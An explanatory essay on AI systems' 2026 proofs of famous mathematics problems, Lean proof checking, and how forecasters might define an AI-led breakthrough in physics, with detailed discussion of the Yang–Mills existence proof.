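# When AI will make a major breakthrough in physics comparable to its results in mathematics

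## What AI did in mathematics in 2026, and why physics is a different test

During 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) systems settled several of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Physicists and forecasters now disagree about whether AI will produce a comparable result in physics, and how soon. The disagreement is at least as much about physics as about AI. Some questions in physics have the form of a mathematical problem, while others can't be answered without a measurement that nobody can yet make.

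AI advanced quickly in mathematics. In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which the questions have known answers. In February 2026 a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to try their models on ten research-level questions. The models solved more than half, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. In May OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used a model to disprove a conjecture in geometry that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. In June Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026), in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*, called this "perhaps the first major mathematical result produced by a machine", but judged that the state of the art as a whole remained limited, an assessment that held for about three months.

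### The results

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. It is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to a fluid, treating the fluid as continuous matter and ignoring its molecules. For an incompressible fluid of constant density they read

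∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,  ∇·u = 0

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure divided by the density, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f any force from outside. Engineers design aircraft with these equations. Yet nobody knew whether a flow in three dimensions that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether the speed at some point can grow without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians call the second outcome a singularity, or blow-up.

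The official problem has four versions, and a proof of any one solves it. Versions A and B state that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, A in unbounded space and B in a space that repeats periodically. Versions C and D state that smoothness can break down in the same two settings, and they allow an outside force if it is smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof of C and D, in which a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, develops a singularity while its energy stays finite. The flow is a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks. The result would be worthless if the force were infinite, because an infinite force can trivially make a fluid move infinitely fast. The hard part was making the huge terms of the equation cancel so precisely that only a smooth force remained.

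About 10,000 AI agents, working in parallel and exchanging messages, found the proof in 88 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the argument relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already built singularities by combining an infinite cascade of well-behaved flows. The combined force in their constructions was rough, an obstacle the AI removed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a proof of the case with no outside force, made with heavy use of AI.

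OpenAI's next announcement, on 6 October, covered 372 open problems at once, with papers on each. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, highlighted two results. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for a whole family of optimisation problems even a slightly better approximate answer is hard to compute. The other was a method for multiplying large numbers that broke a speed barrier that had stood since the 1960s. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234, or 6% of the problems posed. It withdrew three proofs within days and repaired fourteen more, a rate that Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. By their very rough estimate, each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing, whereas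 the Navier–Stokes proof had cost several million.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to complex numbers s, and it says that every zero of the function has real part exactly 1/2, apart from certain zeros that mathematicians understand completely. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that this gives the best possible control over how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the hypothesis and a generalisation of it. He published no paper, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Instead, he released 175,187 files of computer code, containing about 17 million lines. Five days later, a group at Anthropic posted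 a version of about 76,000 lines.

Two more results came by the end of the first week of December. Anthropic and OpenAI, a few hours apart, proved a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979 about two classes of computations, VP and VNP. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes it as a simpler relative of the P versus NP problem, which remains open. Then, on 2 December, Anthropic released Claude's answer to the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles and, in this case, infinitely many dimensions. An operator is a linear rule for moving the points of such a space. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator (one that stretches no vector by more than a fixed factor) must map some smaller closed subspace into itself, other than the subspace containing only zero. Claude constructed a bounded operator that maps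 no such subspace into itself.

### How Lean checks a proof

All the results named above came with code for Lean, a program that checks each line of a formally coded proof against the rules of logic. Leo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft. Mathematicians have since built a shared library for it, Mathlib, which contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

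A Lean proof starts with a formal statement of the theorem, written using definitions from the library. Lean's logic is a form of type theory. A statement is a type, much as "whole number" is a type in an ordinary programming language, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Checking the proof therefore means checking that the object has the stated type, which a computer can do mechanically. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step and rejects the whole proof if any step fails. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the code, how long it is, or whether anybody has understood it.

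Until recently, formal proofs were rare because writing such code took so much work. Formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026 AI systems took over the translation. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines and took 11 days to produce.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has proposed asking about any proof of this kind: is the statement in the code a faithful translation of the original problem, does Lean accept the files without errors, do they really prove that statement, and does the proof rely on a flaw in the kernel? Machines can deal with all but the first, which needs somebody who knows what the problem means. In the Riemann case, Mathlib already contained a statement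 of the hypothesis, and on 21 November, a day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that Alpöge's code proves it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) that every file compiled, that the theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second, independently written kernel found no error in the 1,484,729 declarations on which they depend.

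The invariant subspace problem shows how much wording can matter, because it becomes trivial without the word "closed". For any operator T and nonzero vector x, the finite linear combinations of x, Tx, T²x and so on form a subspace that T maps into itself and that is too small to fill the Hilbert space. Without "closed", every operator would therefore have an invariant subspace, and Claude's theorem would be false. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) tested the proof with and without this condition. Lean rejected the proof when the condition was removed, and three separate checkers accepted it when the condition was in place.

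This kind of verdict is useful for training models, long before publication. Developers improve a reasoning model by having it attempt many problems and reinforcing the attempts that succeed, so they need to know which ones did. An expert may need weeks to judge one hard proof. Lean can check many proofs without an expert, and a persuasive argument with a gap is not rewarded. Proofs that pass can also help train the next model, a use that Burtsev and colleagues expected to grow as formalisation becomes cheaper.

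The other use is in settling disputes about whether a proof is correct. On the day Alpöge published, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same generalised hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. A colleague of Vakil's had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after it went online, Vakil reported that several readers, with the help of AI models, had found problems in it. Alpöge's proof was far longer and nobody could read it, but whether it was correct was settled within a day or so. That did not explain why the proof works. Rubinstein's own 265-page guide to the argument reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen intermediate statements without fully proving them, and anyone who wants the full proofs has to read the Lean code.

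### What the problems had in common

Each of these problems could be stated exactly enough to write in formal code, and nobody needed a laboratory to check the answer. It also helped that most of them had been famous for decades. Mathematicians had agreed in advance that a solution would matter, and generations of failed or partial attempts had left a large stock of methods. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, on a first look, the Riemann proof seems to draw on the full power of modern work in two of the deepest areas of number theory. Aaronson remarks that everyone in mathematics, theoretical computer science and mathematical physics who cared about "solving crisply-stated problems" is now in the same boat.

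The Navier–Stokes equations come from physics, but solving the mathematical problem about them was hardly a breakthrough in physics. Real fluids consist of molecules, so the equations stop applying long before any speed becomes infinite. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that an answer either way would not radically change how anyone models the weather or the climate, because the practical strengths and limits of fluid simulation are well known. The theorem is about the equations, and physicists use other methods to find out how real water behaves.

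### What settles a question in physics

Mathematical physicists take a theory as given and prove theorems about it. Their open problems include Navier–Stokes and the Millennium Prize Problem on Yang–Mills theory, the type of quantum field theory on which modern particle physics is based. A proof settles such a question, and Lean can check it, so what happened in mathematics in 2026 applies almost unchanged to this part of physics.

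Theoretical physicists propose laws and models and work out what follows from them, but they seldom prove things in the mathematician's sense. The path integral, Richard Feynman's method of describing a quantum system by adding up all the ways something could happen, has shaped the subject since the 1940s, yet Burtsev and colleagues note that nobody has fully defined it in rigorous mathematical terms. Theorists trust a calculation when others reproduce it and when it agrees with the cases they already understand. A new theory is harder to establish because it has to account for what physicists already know and eventually predict something they can measure. Until then, its standing depends on the opinion of specialists. On 25 November Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, posted an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity, worked out with the model GPT-6 Astra.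 Two days later VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) described it as unverified and contested. Lean could in principle check the algebra in such a paper, but not whether gravity behaves as the paper proposes.

Physics settles questions by experiment and observation, and its standards are deliberately strict. Particle physicists claim a discovery only when chance alone would produce so strong a signal about once in 3.5 million tries, and they prefer to have a second team find the same thing. Reasoning can't shorten the time it takes to collect data from a detector or build a telescope. Burtsev and colleagues likewise write that automated "AI scientists" in experimental fields are held back by slow reactions and noisy data, whereas mathematics and theoretical physics face far fewer bottlenecks.

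### The theories at issue

Most of the questions that people have in mind when they speak of a breakthrough in physics involve a handful of theories.

Quantum field theory describes particles as excitations of fields that fill space. An electron is a ripple in the electron field, and forces arise because fields act on each other. Some of the theory's predictions agree with measurement to ten digits or more.

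The Standard Model is the tested quantum field theory of all known particles and every force except gravity. In 2012, physicists at the CERN laboratory near Geneva detected the last of its particles, the Higgs boson, 48 years after theorists proposed it. The model contains about twenty numbers, such as the masses of the particles, that physicists must measure because nobody can derive them. It also has no particle that would account for dark matter, the unseen mass whose gravity astronomers infer from the motion of galaxies.

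General relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915, describes gravity as the curvature of space and time. Matter and energy cause this curvature, which determines how things move. Astronomers confirmed in 1919 that the Sun deflects starlight by the predicted amount, and in 2015 instruments in the United States detected gravitational waves, which are ripples in this curvature.

Physicists do not yet have a theory of quantum gravity, which would make general relativity and quantum mechanics consistent with each other. They need one most where gravity is strong and distances are tiny, as at the centre of a black hole. When theorists apply the ordinary methods of quantum field theory to gravity, they get infinities, and removing these requires infinitely many new constants, each of which would have to be measured. Several candidate theories avoid this problem, the best known being string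 theory. But the effects that would distinguish them should become strong only at energies about 10¹⁵ times those of the largest particle collider, so there is no near prospect of a direct test. A mathematician would find very little here that is stated as a definite problem.

### Where physics stood in early December 2026

AI already calculates at the level of a research physicist. GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of 50 unpublished research problems on the TheoPhysEval test. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports how quickly physicists have changed the way they work. Edward Witten, the most-cited living theorist, credits Claude in recent papers. Juan Maldacena, another leading theorist, uses OpenAI's models to search the literature and do calculations, and finds that colleagues now attempt some calculations that were once too long. Andreas Karch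 of the University of Texas at Austin keeps AI agents running around the clock. Each day he has Astra check one of his old papers for mistakes, and it nearly always returns comments.

These are gains in calculating, reading and checking, and none is a discovery about nature. Kagan-Kans doubts that physics will necessarily follow the path of mathematics, because claims in physics have to hold up in experiments and its largest questions are still posed so loosely that nobody can say how soon AI will help with them.

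## What would count as a comparable result in physics

Two forecasters could agree on everything AI will do next year and still disagree about whether it will make a breakthrough in physics, because "breakthrough" has no fixed meaning. Definitions cause trouble even in mathematics. In late November 2026, *Millennium Prize Problems*, an entry in the online encyclopedia MathWorld, listed the Riemann hypothesis's mathematical status as "solved" but its status with the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, as "active". Anyone who had bet on the outcome would have won or lost depending on which status the bet named.

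Wording mattered for the Navier–Stokes problem too. In September, Scientific American reported that OpenAI had solved the problem as written, but not the version many experts had in mind, in which no outside force acts on the fluid. For the ten weeks until Alpöge and Buckmaster released their proof for that version, a forecaster could have defended either answer to whether the problem had been solved.

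Physics has fewer exact statements to make forecasts about than mathematics does. *AI and the Research–Education Environment of Physics* (Thais, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) summarises a discussion in Santa Barbara among more than twenty physicists, who objected to the claim that AI will "solve" physics in some number of years. They called it ill-defined because physicists go on making testable predictions after they have explained any particular observation. A forecast therefore needs a narrower target than "solving" physics.

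### What to test for

According to its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018), the Clay Mathematics Institute chose its seven problems from "important classic questions that have resisted solution over the years". Those two criteria, fame and difficulty, are best judged before a result is announced, because otherwise a company could announce a result and explain afterwards why it was important.

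FrontierMath, a collection of hard problems for testing AI, includes 49 open problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes how their proposers and referees graded each one before anyone had solved it. By autumn 2026, AI systems and people working with them had solved 6 of the 22 "moderately interesting" problems, 2 of the 18 that would be a "solid result", 1 of the 6 "major advances" and 1 of the 3 "breakthroughs". Physicists could grade their own open problems in the same way to decide what would count as a comparable result.

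A problem can be famous without many people having worked on it. The existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory is half of a Millennium Prize Problem, yet the physics blogger 4gravitons (2026), in *Yang-Mills Exists*, recalls that few people attempted it, because most physicists knew too little mathematics, most mathematicians knew too little physics, and the problem seemed too hard and not urgent enough to build a career on. An AI that solves a problem of this kind succeeds where few people had tried, whereas the Riemann hypothesis had defeated generations of specialists.

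A computer can check some answers by running a program, verifying a formal proof or repeating a numerical calculation. But *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) points out that only experts can judge whether an explanation is significant, or under what conditions a physical approximation holds. An expert also has to check that the statement in a formal proof matches the problem. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) found that the theorem OpenAI first offered them was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The five physicists wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's submission passed.

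Specialists may also disagree about whether a result solves the problem. Before the result came out, 4gravitons expected Yang–Mills to be partly a social problem, in which one expert would consider it solved and another would find the same solution completely unsatisfactory.

A result can also pass all these tests without changing what physicists believe. An older summary by the Clay Mathematics Institute notes that most physicists take the mass gap for granted and use it to explain why nobody sees a quark on its own. A proof would be a major achievement, but it would confirm what they already assume. The physicists in Santa Barbara put the highest value on predictions made before the experiment. The astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026) goes further in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, arguing that success in mathematics has limited implications for sciences that advance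 by experiment. His argument is a good reason not to count a proof as a discovery about nature, but it is weaker for theoretical physics, where much of the work is deriving consequences from known laws.

The remaining question is how much of the work the AI did. *Mathematics*, an essay from late 2025, sets a very strict standard under which people could not choose even the data, the literature or the algorithms. The Navier–Stokes proof fails that test, since people chose the problem, and the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together. A more useful rule is to call a result AI-led if its decisive ideas or steps came from an AI system, whoever chose the problem. Some cases will still be hard to classify. Of the ten FrontierMath problems solved, AI alone solved five,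 and people working with AI solved the other five, including the one "breakthrough". Classifying that result would require knowing who suggested what.

### Five levels of result

It helps to sort results by what it takes to establish them. The table gives a human example of each kind.

| Level | Kind of result | Human example | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A routine calculation | The Moon's positions in the first *Nautical Almanac*, for 1767 | Two people did the same sums and a third compared them |
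| 2 | An open calculation within a given theory | Julian Schwinger's correction to the magnetism of the electron, 1948 | It matched a measurement, and other theorists could repeat it |
| 3 | A proof of a famous open statement about an established theory | Richard Schoen and Shing-Tung Yau's proof that an isolated system in general relativity can't have negative total energy, 1979 | Mathematicians checked the argument |
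| 4 | A new theory or explanation that specialists accept | The explanation of superconductivity by John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer, 1957 | It accounted for what experimenters had measured |
| 5 | A new claim about nature confirmed by experiment or observation | Gravitational waves, predicted in 1916 and observed in 2015 | Two detectors recorded the same signal |

A lower-level result can be more important than a higher-level one. Schwinger calculated that the electron's magnetism is about 0.1% stronger than the simplest quantum theory predicts. The calculation's agreement with experiment helped convince physicists to trust quantum field theory. Schoen and Yau's theorem is a landmark, but most relativists already expected it to be true.

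AI has clearly reached level 1. Kagan-Kans reports that in October 2026 a physicist found Claude could reproduce the core of his doctoral thesis in 10 hours. The original work had taken him a year and 500 pages of calculation by hand. The problems in the TheoPhysEval test take leading physicists about a day each. Suvrat Raju, who created the test, doesn't plan a second edition because his contributors had already supplied the hardest problems they could. Anything harder would be open research, which begins at level 2 and has no known answers to mark against.

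The boundary between levels 4 and 5 must be drawn carefully because a discovery has two parts. Schindler (2025) argues in *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* that to discover a new kind of thing, scientists must observe it and have an at least partly correct understanding of what they observed. Joseph Priestley isolated oxygen in 1774 but thought it was ordinary air without phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. Antoine Lavoisier recognised it as a new gas by 1777. Schindler checked this account against the Nobel Prizes in Physics from 1972 to 2024 and found that they supported it.

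AI could supply either part, and in a weak sense it has long helped with the observing. Particle physicists were already using neural networks to recognise patterns in the 1990s, and Smidt (2026) describes in *Physics Is Different* how machine learning now supports almost every stage of data processing at the Large Hadron Collider. A forecast that requires AI only to "contribute to" a discovery in physics came true years ago.

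The famous proofs of 2026 correspond to level 3, so a comparable result in physics would also be at level 3 if "comparable" means the same kind of achievement. If it means an achievement that matters as much to physicists as the Riemann hypothesis does to mathematicians, the standard is probably level 4 or 5.

### The candidate problems

The mass gap is the most precisely stated candidate. The official problem asks for a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four-dimensional spacetime for every compact simple gauge group (roughly, every basic type of continuous symmetry such a theory can be built on), and that it has a mass gap. Having a mass gap means that every state except empty space has at least some fixed energy Δ > 0. The answer would be a level 3 proof, confirmed by Lean and by specialists who check its definitions. The Clay Mathematics Institute says that experiments and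 computer simulations already suggest a gap, so no new measurement is necessary. There is a separate dispute over whether OpenAI's proof of existence should count without a proof of the mass gap.

High-temperature superconductivity still has no accepted explanation. A superconductor carries current without resistance, and in the 1957 theory this happens because vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found superconductivity in a copper oxide at a surprisingly high temperature, and related compounds later passed 130 kelvin, about −140 °C. Most theorists doubt that vibrations alone can bind the pairs in these materials. A full explanation would identify what binds them, account for the materials' other odd properties, and make it possible to calculate from a compound's composition the temperature at which it becomes superconducting. It would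 be at level 4 because specialists would judge it. The most convincing evidence would be a correct prediction about a compound that nobody had yet made.

A room-temperature superconductor would count even if nobody understood why it worked. Laboratories would check that the material's resistance falls to zero and that it expels magnetic fields, and others would repeat the measurements on their own samples. These checks can be quick. In July 2023 a South Korean team claimed to have made such a material, LK-99, and within weeks other laboratories had traced its behaviour to an impurity. The resolution criteria would have to specify ordinary pressure, because some hydrogen-rich compounds superconduct at around −23 °C when squeezed to more than a million times atmospheric pressure. A room-temperature superconductor is the only level 5 candidate that a few ordinary laboratories could confirm.

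Astronomers have seen the effect attributed to dark matter but don't know its cause. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,675 people, mostly readers of a physics magazine and members of the American Physical Society, for the most likely explanation. A combination of causes led with 20.6%, followed by light particles such as axions with 17.4%, a change to the law of gravity with 11.5% and heavy particles with 10.0%. This was an open online poll, not a sample of specialists, but it shows that several kinds of explanation still have support. If the answer is a particle, a model that only proposed the right one would not settle the question. Physicists would also want its mass, a signal in a detector, confirmation by a second team, and a calculation showing that enough of it exists to explain the motion of galaxies.

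A solution to the black hole information problem would be harder to check. In 1974 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes emit radiation and slowly evaporate. His calculation implies that information about whatever fell in is destroyed, which is impossible according to quantum mechanics. A solution would show step by step how the information gets out, or why quantum mechanics fails. No telescope could confirm it in the foreseeable future, because the radiation from a black hole as heavy as the Sun is colder than a ten-millionth of a kelvin, and the background radiation that fills space masks it. Specialists would have to decide whether the solution was right, and they disagree about whether the information survives. In the survey by Afshordi and colleagues, 54.2% thought that it does and 18.8% that it is lost. *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (Chen, Halper and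 Afshordi, 2025) reports almost the same figures from a 2024 poll of 85 participants at a conference on black holes.

Opinion is even more divided on quantum gravity. String theory was the most popular named candidate in the larger survey, with 18.9%, followed by the view that gravity is not quantum, with 17.7%. Another 28.7% had no opinion. A successful theory would have to reproduce general relativity and quantum field theory wherever each is known to work, and give finite answers where they conflict. A theory that did this would still be only one more candidate. Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on whether physicists are next, warns that AI can produce theories that are consistent but impossible to test. A theory could still gain acceptance at level 4 without a new experiment, for instance by deriving one of the Standard Model's measured numbers without any adjustable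 parameters. To reach level 5, it would have to predict something new that an experiment then found.

### One question under three sets of rules

Suppose a forecasting site asks, "Will AI make a major breakthrough in physics by the end of 2027?" The site could use any of the following resolution criteria, each of which also requires the result to be AI-led.

1. By 31 December 2027, somebody has published a Lean proof of a statement from a list fixed when the question opens, two independently written kernels accept it, and a panel confirms that the formal statement matches the problem.
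2. By 31 December 2027, at least four out of five specialists, named when the question opens, have stated in writing that a result answers one of the six problems above.
3. By 31 December 2027, two independent teams have published measurements that confirm a new prediction, which the AI-led work made public before either team took its data.

Suppose that in March 2027 a company publishes a theory of copper-oxide superconductors. Its physicists chose the problem, and its AI model found the mechanism. The theory gives the correct superconducting transition temperatures for forty known compounds and predicts a transition at 190 kelvin, at ordinary pressure, for a compound nobody has made. By October, four of the five named specialists say they are convinced. In November a laboratory makes the compound and measures a transition at 187 kelvin. A second laboratory publishes the same finding in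 February 2028.

Even a forecaster who predicted all of these events would need to know which criterion applied before answering. Under the first criterion, the answer is no, and a later deadline would not change it, because the company has proved no theorem on the list. Under the second, the answer is yes from October. Under the third, it is no because the second laboratory is two months late.

By contrast, if a company released a proof of the mass gap on 20 December 2027, the proof might meet the first criterion within days. It probably would not meet the second that quickly, since Douglas and colleagues took about two weeks to report on OpenAI's existence proof, working with material they already had. The proof alone could never meet the third, because it would contain no new prediction for an experiment to confirm.

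The choice of specialists can matter as much as the deadline. The five physicists who examined the Yang–Mills result would make a reasonable panel for the mass gap. A neutral panel would be harder to choose for the information problem. Afshordi and colleagues found that people who think information escapes in Hawking's radiation also favour string theory far more often than would be expected by chance. A panel drawn mainly from string theorists might accept a solution that other specialists in gravity would reject.

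### Prizes as a criterion

Leaving the decision to a prize committee would nearly guarantee a no for a question about 2027, even though a committee has expertise and no stake in the forecast. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* require a solution to appear in an approved outlet, to have been public there for at least two years and to have won general acceptance among mathematicians before the institute will consider it, so nothing published in 2026 or later can win by the end of 2027. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the first Millennium problem to be solved, in 2002 and 2003, and the institute announced the award in 2010. Some solvers may also choose not to claim a prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* quotes OpenAI as saying that it does not intend to claim the prize for that result.

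The Nobel Prize in Physics often comes decades after the work it recognizes. *The Nobel Prize delay* (Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) measured the time between publication and award. Before 1940, about 61% of physics prizes came within ten years and 11% after more than twenty. From 1985 to about 2013, 15% came within ten years and 60% after more than twenty. Peter Higgs and François Englert won in 2013 for predicting the Higgs boson in the 1960s.

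The prize also goes to at most three people, as *The Nobel prizes in physics for astrophysics and gravitation* (2021) explains, so if the committee honoured an AI-led discovery at all, it would name the human collaborators. A loosely worded question could also resolve yes without an AI-led discovery. In 2024 John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the physics prize for work that made modern machine learning possible, and a question about "a Nobel Prize in Physics for AI" might have resolved yes as a result. A fair version would specify an AI-led result about nature and, given the delays that Becattini and colleagues measured, would have to stay open into the 2040s.

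## The Yang–Mills existence proof and the view that the breakthrough has come

On 26 October 2026, seven weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI reported that one of its models had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory in four-dimensional spacetime. People who think AI has already made its breakthrough in physics can cite this result, because it answers a famous question about a theory that physicists use every day, and Lean has checked the proof. But many physicists were unmoved, because they had relied on the theory for about fifty years without worrying about whether it existed.

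### The theory

Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills published their theory in 1954 as a generalisation of electromagnetism. Two beams of light pass through each other almost without effect, because the electromagnetic field has no electric charge. A Yang–Mills field carries the kind of charge it acts on, so it acts on itself, which makes its equations far harder to solve. The strong force, which binds quarks into protons and neutrons, works this way and is carried by particles called gluons. Pure Yang–Mills theory has gluons but no quarks. Adding quarks gives quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the accepted theory of the strong force.

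Yang saw a flaw in the theory from the start. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), a Chinese article on the proof, recounts a 2019 conversation in which he recalled that the equations seemed to require a charged particle with no mass, which nobody had ever seen. Wolfgang Pauli had found similar equations earlier and kept them to himself for this reason. Yang and Mills published anyway, partly because they found the theory beautiful and partly because field theory still lacked a precise mathematical form, so the problem might be solved later.

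Physicists now think that gluons never appear alone and that everything built from them is heavy. Antipov (2026) explains in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами* that the quarks' own mass accounts for very little of the mass of a human body. Nearly all of it comes from the energy of the quarks' motion and interaction, in which the massless gluons have a major role.

### What a proof of existence has to show

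To predict anything from the theory, physicists average over every possible configuration A of the field. After a standard step that treats time like a fourth direction in space, the average of a quantity O is

⟨O⟩ = (1/Z) ∫ O(A) e^(−S(A)) dA

where S(A), the action, is larger for fields that vary more violently, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This looks like an ordinary average from a statistics course. But a field has a value at each of infinitely many points, and mathematicians have no uniform way of integrating over infinitely many variables. The symbol dA has no meaning by itself.

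The same trouble appears in calculations as infinities. The field fluctuates at every wavelength, however short. If a theorist counts only the fluctuations down to some distance a, the average squared strength of the field at a point grows roughly as 1/a⁴, so halving a multiplies it by about sixteen. Physicists learned to absorb such infinities into the measured constants of the theory, which gave them excellent predictions but did not define the theory itself. Sourav Chatterjee, a mathematician at Stanford, remarks in his lecture slides, *Yang–Mills for mathematicians*, that physicists calculate accurately "without really understanding what these objects are".

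One remedy is to replace spacetime with a lattice of points a distance *a* apart, inside a finite box, as Kenneth Wilson did in 1974. Each link between neighbouring points carries an element of the theory's symmetry group. The action is a sum of contributions from every small square of the lattice, each of which depends on the four elements around the square's edge. A box with 100 points in each of the four directions has 400 million links, so the number of variables is finite and the average is well defined. In 2008 a European team calculated the mass of the proton using a lattice that included quarks, and came within a few per cent of the measured value.

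The lattice is only scaffolding. It spoils the symmetry of space, since a grid looks the same after a quarter turn and different after a turn of ten degrees. A proof of existence must therefore let the spacing shrink to zero and the box grow without limit, and show that the averages settle on finite values. The strength of the force has to change along the way. In 1973 David Gross and Frank Wilczek, and independently David Politzer, discovered that a Yang–Mills force weakens at short distances, a property called asymptotic freedom. For the symmetry group SU(N), the coupling g that goes with spacing a is approximately

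g(a)² ≈ 24π² / (11 N ln(1/(aΛ)))

where Λ is a fixed constant that sets the scale of the theory. (For the strong force, N is 3.) As a goes to zero the logarithm grows and g goes to zero, so on very fine grids the field hardly acts on itself. This is the main reason for expecting the limit to exist.

Other theories fail the test. In 2021 Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin published a proof that the simplest interacting field theory in four dimensions, known as φ⁴, loses its interactions as the grid becomes finer, leaving only a theory of particles that do not affect one another. So it was a real possibility, at least to a mathematician, that a theory with a long record of good predictions had no exact mathematical definition.

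The limit must also satisfy a set of axioms that Konrad Osterwalder and Robert Schrader formulated in the 1970s. The axioms concern correlation functions, the averages of products of fields at several points. These functions must not be too singular, and they must stay the same when all the points are rotated or shifted together or listed in a different order. Measurements must become independent of each other as the distance between them grows, a condition called clustering. Under the least obvious axiom, reflection positivity, certain averages that combine a set of points with its mirror image in time cannot be negative. Without it, the theory would give negative probabilities when converted back to ordinary time. Osterwalder and Schrader proved that correlation functions with these properties determine a full quantum theory, with a space of states, the symmetries of special relativity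 and no negative energies.

But a theory can satisfy the axioms without being Yang–Mills theory. A field whose particles never interact satisfies all of them. *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, Jaffe and Witten's official statement of the prize problem, therefore also requires that the fields correspond to those physicists build from the Yang–Mills field, and that they behave at short distances as asymptotic freedom predicts.

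### The programme of the 1980s

By the end of the 1970s, mathematical physicists including James Glimm and Arthur Jaffe had constructed interacting theories in two and three spacetime dimensions. Four dimensions are harder because the infinities are worse. Tadeusz Balaban made the most sustained attempt on Yang–Mills theory, publishing a long series of papers during the 1980s.

Balaban started from a very fine lattice and divided it into small blocks. He averaged the field over each block and integrated over the fluctuations inside it, which left a theory on a coarser lattice with a slightly different action. He repeated this until the lattice spacing reached a fixed size. Asymptotic freedom keeps the coupling small throughout, so each step is close to a calculation that can be done exactly. The difficulty is in showing that the errors do not accumulate over an unlimited number of steps,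 and that regions where the field is so strong that the approximation fails are too rare to invalidate the argument.

He proved ultraviolet stability, which means that Z, suitably normalised, stays between e^(−cV) and e^(cV), where V is the volume of the box and the constant c does not depend on the lattice spacing. Z therefore neither grows without limit nor shrinks to zero as the lattice becomes finer. He did not go on to control the correlation functions, and the axioms cannot be applied without them. The papers were so long and technical that few people mastered them. In 2011 Jonathan Dimock began publishing a new account of the method, using a simpler theory as the example.

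The AI built on this groundwork. According to Huxiu, mathematicians had laid out the rough route in the 1980s, but the large amount of calculation that remained was too painful for people to finish.

### Why the mass gap is a separate question

Existence is the first half of the prize problem. The second half, the mass gap, is still open and would not follow from the axioms. Clustering requires only that measurements become independent as the distance r between them grows without limit. A mass gap Δ requires their correlation to fall at least as fast as e^(−Δr), in units where the speed of light and Planck's constant are 1. If the correlation is a thousandth at some large distance, it is about a millionth at twice that distance. Electromagnetism without charged matter is a consistent quantum theory with no gap, because the photon has no mass. In that theory, doubling the distance divides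 the correlation between field strengths by only sixteen.

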